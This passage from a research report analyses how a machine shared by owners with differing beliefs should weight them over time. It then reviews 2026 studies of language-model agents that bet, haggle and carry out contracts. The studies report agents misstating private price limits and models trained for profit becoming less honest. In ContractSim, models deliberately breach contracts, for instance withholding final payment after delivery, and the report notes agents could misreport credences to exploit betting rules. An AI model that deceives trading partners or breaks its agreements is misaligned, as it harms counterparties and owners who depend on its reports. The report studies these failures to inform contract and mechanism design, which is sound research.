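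The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities, as calculated before the machine starts, *w*<sub>A</sub>E<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub>E<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>], for some pair of weights. (This step requires the machine to be able to choose between policies at random.) Each expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, using that owner's own probabilities. The machine can choose its action separately for each observation, so it maximises each observation's contribution to the sum. In that contribution, each owner's weight is multiplied by the probability that owner gave the observation. If the owners have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and can be factored out, so the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If their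 beliefs differ, the weights shift by the same arithmetic as wealth in a Kelly market.

Both papers illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what color it is. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

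If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy. After the robot sees that the cake is red, Alice's interests count for 0.9 and Bob's for 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

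A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't do this. If it gives Alice's utility a weight *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − *r*), and giving them half each scores 20 for any *r*. So whatever the color, it gives the cake to Alice if *r* is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, and splits it if *r* is between the two. At exactly two thirds, giving Alice the whole cake ties with giving them half each, so the robot could use the color to break the tie. But Bob would then get at most half, which is worth 20 to him instead of 27.

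The robot splits the cake when the disagreement is small enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the all-or-nothing policy would be worth 18 to each, and under the formula the robot would cut the cake instead.

Pareto optimality here is judged by each owner's own beliefs, the standard disputed in the previous section. The all-or-nothing policy always produces a total value of 30, and cutting the cake always produces 40. An observer who used any single probability for both people would therefore conclude that the bet lowers their total value, so the belief-neutral criterion rejects it. The theorem shows what owners should want if they trust their own forecasts, without showing that this trust is justified.

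### Weights, fallbacks and false reports

The theorem rules out some policies but doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. For example, even a machine that puts all the weight on A and ignores B is Pareto optimal. As Critch points out, the owners still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare the result with its fallback.

Equal starting weights aren't always acceptable to both agents. Suppose A is 90% sure that the cake is red and B is 50% sure. If it is red, the weights become 64% for A and 36% for B. A's weight isn't high enough to get the whole cake, so the robot cuts it. If it is green, B has 83% of the weight and gets the whole cake. A expects 18 from this policy and B expects 25. If the two would otherwise cut the cake themselves and get 20 each, A would do better to refuse.

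If A's starting weight is raised to about 53%, cutting the cake and giving all of it to A are tied when the robot sees red. The formula doesn't determine which to choose. If the robot breaks the tie by giving A the whole cake 37% of the time, each owner expects 21.3, which is better than their fallback. Critch suggests adjusting the owners' utilities slightly to prevent such ties, so that the weights alone can select the compromise they want.

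The theorem also assumes that the owners' beliefs are known. If Alice and Bob have equal weights but Alice reports only a 50% chance of red, a red cake still gives her enough priority to get all of it. After a green cake, Bob's priority is only 64%, so the robot cuts the cake. Under their true beliefs, Alice's expectation rises from 27 to 29 and Bob's falls to 18. If Bob also reports 50%, their reports agree, so the robot always cuts the cake and each gets 20. Alice could also exaggerate her fallback to get a higher starting weight. Critch leaves honest reporting as an open problem and suggests starting with the mechanism-design literature.

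Another open problem is what to do when one owner knows something useful that the other doesn't. Both papers assume that each owner knows what the other believes and has already learned whatever it wants from the disagreement. If Bob has seen the baker's order form, Alice should want to see it too, and might accept a lower starting weight in exchange. Critch proposes that each owner could state its beliefs as a function of the other's, and a program would then look for a pair consistent with both functions. There may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear which one the program should choose.

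### Keeping the deal after losing the bet

Alice agreed to the robot's policy because she expected to win. If the cake turns out to be green, she gets nothing and may prefer to unplug the robot and take half. Critch and Russell think making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, but only "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled.

Repeated observations can make one owner's position much worse. Suppose a shared machine handles a series of shipments, and agent A always assigns a 90% chance to punctual delivery while agent B always assigns 50%. If they start with equal weights and five of the first ten shipments are late, A's weight falls to 0.6%, and the machine works almost entirely for B. A's owner would then have little reason to keep maintaining the machine or paying for its electricity.

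The prospect of a breach affects the deal from the beginning. If Alice and Bob both expect the loser to insist on half the cake, the bet is worthless and they are back to 20 each. A penalty for breaking the agreement recovers part of the gain. Suppose the loser could seize half the cake, worth 20, but would then owe damages worth 12. The robot can keep the loser in the deal by offering something worth 8, which it does by cutting the cake 40% of the time instead of giving the winner everything. The winner then expects 26, and before they see the cake, each owner expects

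0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2.

This is less than 27, but Alice and Bob can rely on it. For a machine that runs for years, the equivalent is a minimum priority for each owner, high enough that neither ever gains by leaving. Each owner expects its own forecasts to prove better than the other's, so each has to accept that it will probably be the one giving something up.

Companies can sue over a breach, though the Auris dispute, over a contract signed in 2019, did not reach a final ruling until 2026. Critch and Russell are mainly concerned with two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, and no court could be relied on to enforce that agreement. They also note that their model leaves out the fact that owners usually live in the world where their machine acts and may keep some control over the machine. A nation that could copy the system or shut it down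 would have a better fallback after losing priority than it had when it signed, so a floor based on the original fallback would be too low to keep it in the agreement.

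## How current AI agents handle private information and uncertain contracts

All of these schemes require an agent to have a credence, state it as a number, bet in line with it and honour the deal. Researchers tested each of these abilities in language models during 2026, but never all of them together. Some of the studies involve an uncertain event. The others involve haggling over prices, so they show how models handle private information but not how they trade on beliefs.

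### Do models bet on the probabilities they state?

Suppose A tells its owner that the parts are 90% likely to arrive on time. This number is a good basis for a bet only if A would also buy claims at 0.85 and refuse them at 0.95. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models for this kind of consistency. Each model saw 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

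The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. One asked for a probability. Four offered a bet that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't, which is the same as buying claims at prices from 0.33 down to 0.05. Eight more presented the same choices without mentioning a bet, using either a probability threshold or a statement of how bad one kind of error was relative to the other.

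The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to accepting bets at the right probabilities, and its choices changed little with the framing. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. For the best models, a model's stated probability alone predicted its other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers did together.

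This is the most direct evidence that current models could use the rules in this report. But the bets were for points, and none had a price above 0.33, so the study doesn't show how a model behaves at 0.70, where it risks more than it can win. The bets also came from the researchers, whereas A could learn something about B's evidence from a bet that B offered.

A model's stated probability can also omit information that its decisions reflect. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical cases and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one session and a decision in another. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after the researchers controlled for the stated probability. This improvement was small for the strongest models. For weaker ones, a rule that relies on stated probabilities would use a worse forecast than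 the agent could have acted on.

Bets on several related events are riskier, because the probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's daily return was to be in various ranges, then calculated the profit an opponent could guarantee by trading at those probabilities. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. With claims that pay $1, an opponent could buy the first two for a total of $0.7833, sell the third for $0.8167, and keep about three cents whatever happened.

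The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per $1 claim for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, so an owner's unrelated notes might make an agent easier to exploit.

Two agents pricing delivery in each of several weeks could avoid this problem if their shared program adjusted each report to the nearest consistent set of probabilities before computing the bet. This wouldn't give either agent a new way to lie, because an inconsistent report would have the same effect as some consistent one.

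Smolin and Wilder also found that chance affects what a model believes. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. If two copies with the same files disagree, their owners should therefore rerun each copy's reasoning several times to see how much of the gap remains.

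### Betting against other agents and the market

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other after receiving readings of the same hidden fact. One agent's reading was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time, and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, the agents divided their bets among the possible outcomes, and the winners split the pool. The agent with perfect information ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, as the theory of Kelly betting predicts.

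In a second market, two agents received identical information and should have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents bet everything on one outcome, which a Kelly bettor would do only when certain, so a single round in which their guesses differed could ruin one of them permanently. Since the agents had to bet in every round, the experiment doesn't show whether a poorly informed agent would have declined to bet if allowed.

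Agents can decline to trade in a public market, but early results there were poor. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each in real money to trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. On the exchange Kalshi, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they traded for only the last month and could search for markets themselves, they lost an average of 1.1%. Models that did more research didn't get better results.

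Newer models have replaced several of these and may well do better. An agent that loses to a market could still beat another agent. On Kalshi, a model has to beat a price that reflects many traders' information, while A only has to forecast better than B.

Some designers limit a model's control over its stake. Zhang and colleagues didn't let any model put more than 15% of its account into one market. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading system in which one module makes the forecast and another sets the stake at a quarter of the Kelly amount.

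### Haggling with private information

When A buys claims, its credence plays the same role as the secret maximum price of a buyer haggling over a used car. Studies of haggling can therefore show whether models misstate such maximums, even if the haggling doesn't involve an uncertain event.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of identical models trade everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, played 80 trials in each of four conditions. The conditions differed in who knew the other agent's limit: both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither.

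When only one agent knew the other's limit, it was often misleading about its own. One seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Another model, acting as judge, gave the informed agents average honesty scores of 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true.

The informed agents did worse than their opponents. With all five models, the uninformed side got 58% to 70% of the gain as the buyer and 62% to 68% as the seller. Uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of trials. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible, and they conceded more.

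Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its own gain as a buyer or a seller. It then got much better prices against an untrained opponent, but its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 when it was trained as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on the deals they accepted. A betting rule should therefore be tested against agents trained to profit from it, because a general-purpose model may overlook a loophole that a trained one would find.

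Price haggling leaves out an important part of betting on beliefs, which is that A may have to reconsider its own forecast after learning B's credence. A buyer who learns the lowest price the seller will accept for a bag of rice doesn't have to reconsider how much the rice is worth to them.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment for a product with uncertain demand. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. Nine models took part in 9,840 negotiations across all versions of the study. In the main test, the models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark of perfectly rational agents. They still captured 95.4% of the possible gain, but their slower pace used up 21% to 34% of it when the researchers counted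 each round of delay as a cost.

The weakest models from the three companies, one from each, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the companies' strongest models never did. A program could catch such mistakes by checking the expected profit before the agent signs. For a bet, it would only have to compare the price with the agent's credence.

An owner's instructions can also change who gains. The prompts stated how much each side would lose from delay. The experiment's design explained part of the variation in how the sides divided the gain, and these figures accounted for 90% of that part. An owner could give its agent a figure that makes it more patient than the owner is, much as an agent in Nash bargaining can claim a better fallback than it has.

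The agents in Liang and Xu's study couldn't make the payment depend on actual sales. The study therefore shows how models negotiate when one side has more information, but not whether they would use a contingent contract to settle a disagreement about demand.

Agents have also traded for real people, again by haggling. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office. They made 186 deals worth over $4,000, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two of the experiment's four versions, participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Liang and Xu report that the stronger agents sold for more and bought for less.

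Their results suggest this advantage is less predictable when the agents come from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Using a formula such as Even Odds would make haggling skill irrelevant, but the agent with better forecasts would still have an advantage.

### Writing an uncertain contract and keeping it

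*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies a negotiation much closer to the delivery deal. In a test called ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. Ingredient prices change, food spoils and some supplies never reach the caterer. Only the caterer knows how likely these problems are. The researchers ran every pairing of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol three times in each of six settings, and the agents agreed on a contract in 159 of the 162 negotiations.

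When nothing was uncertain, the contracts were close to the best possible. But in one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and in the other, seven did. Across all six settings, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them found better contracts without revealing any private information.

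Part of the problem was that the models rarely wrote contingency clauses. They could have agreed to reduce the next payment after a short delivery, add the missing food to a later delivery, or allow substitute dishes. When the prompt encouraged such clauses, the models added them, but the contracts were barely more likely to succeed, possibly because a useful clause requires a good estimate of how often deliveries will fall short and what each shortfall costs.

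ContractSim is relevant to trades based on beliefs because the two sides know different things about the risks. But it doesn't elicit credences from either agent, so if a contract has no penalty for short deliveries, we can't tell whether the agents agreed about the risk or overlooked a trade that would have suited both.

The researchers separately tested whether models fulfil their contracts, using 180 ready-made ones. Against a program that kept its promises as long as its partner did, the models breached the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving the food. Making contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of customer breaches and 56% of supplier breaches as deliberate.

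We can't infer from these rates how the models would behave under an enforceable contract, because the researchers prompted them to maximise their own utility and breaking the contract carried no legal penalty. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompts forbade the agent from breaching first or gave it incentives such as future dealings with the same partner. Some breaches are unavoidable, since the researchers' own rule-following supplier broke the contract in 2.8% of games.

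For a simple bet, a program can prevent non-payment by holding both stakes until the outcome is known. It can't deliver late parts or pay for an emergency flight, so a delivery contract still depends on other forms of enforcement.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) compares two ways of enforcing an agreement. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a small board and give up a chip of the right colour for each square, so they may need each other's chips. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards.

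On boards where both players needed help, the kind of contract made a large difference.

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language, applied by a judge model | 46% |
| Structured contract, applied automatically | 79% |

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to reach the goal. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, often because they thought it already covered what they needed.

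On boards where only one player needed help and promises were unenforced, no model found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone. Structured contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player had no significant gain. Under all three bargaining rules discussed earlier, the stronger player would have received some of the gain in return for its help. CT-Bench has no uncertain events, so its results concern enforcement and bargaining power, not beliefs. They still suggest that A and B should write the delivery date, the source that settles it and the payments in a form a program can apply.

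### The missing comparison of betting rules

No published study appears to have compared the main betting rules with AI agents on both sides. Gu and colleagues compared several ways of sizing bets on models' forecasts, but with bets placed against market prices. They found that returns from Kelly betting varied especially widely, because the rule sizes bets as if the model's disagreement with the market were a true advantage. A bad estimate can therefore lead to a very large bet.

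Other experiments each tested only one rule. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* trained models to choose their wagers under its own payment formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents trade with a logarithmic market maker, but a fixed formula set how much each agent bet. Qian used a betting pool.

A direct comparison could be inexpensive, since Qian's whole study cost $138.76 in model fees. Researchers would give two agents different evidence about a forecasting question, let each reason about it, and then make two copies of each agent with its reasoning so far. One copy would state its credence with nothing at stake, and the other would learn the betting rule and make a report that determined the bet. The average difference between the two answers over many questions would show how much agents misreport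 under each rule.

The theory predicts large differences between the rules. The table shows A's best response if B honestly reports 0.5 and A knows this. Each agent has a ceiling of 1 or, in the Kelly market, a wealth of 1.

| Rule | A's most profitable report | A's gain if honest | A's gain from its best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint price, betting up to the ceiling | Just above 0.5 | 0.286 | Almost 0.80 |
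| Nash bargaining | Just above 0.5 | 0.40 | Almost 0.80 |
| Kelly market (expected log growth) | About 0.82 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| Even Odds | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the models reported honestly under every rule, there would be no reason to accept the small bets under Even Odds. Some misreporting might be tolerable too. If A and B shaded their reports equally, the midpoint price would stay at 0.70, and the midpoint rule would be worse for them than Even Odds only if shading prevented more than 44% of their bets.

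The researchers should repeat the test with agents trained for profit under each rule. In theory, this training would make agents less honest under the midpoint rule but not under Even Odds. The researchers should also let some pairs bet again or change their ceilings, since either can make lying profitable under Even Odds.

The experiment should also test whether agents learn from each other's offers. The earlier example with a factory report and a port report would work well because we know the agents should refuse to bet at any price. If they bet anyway, the expected gain that the rule divides between them comes from a mistake.
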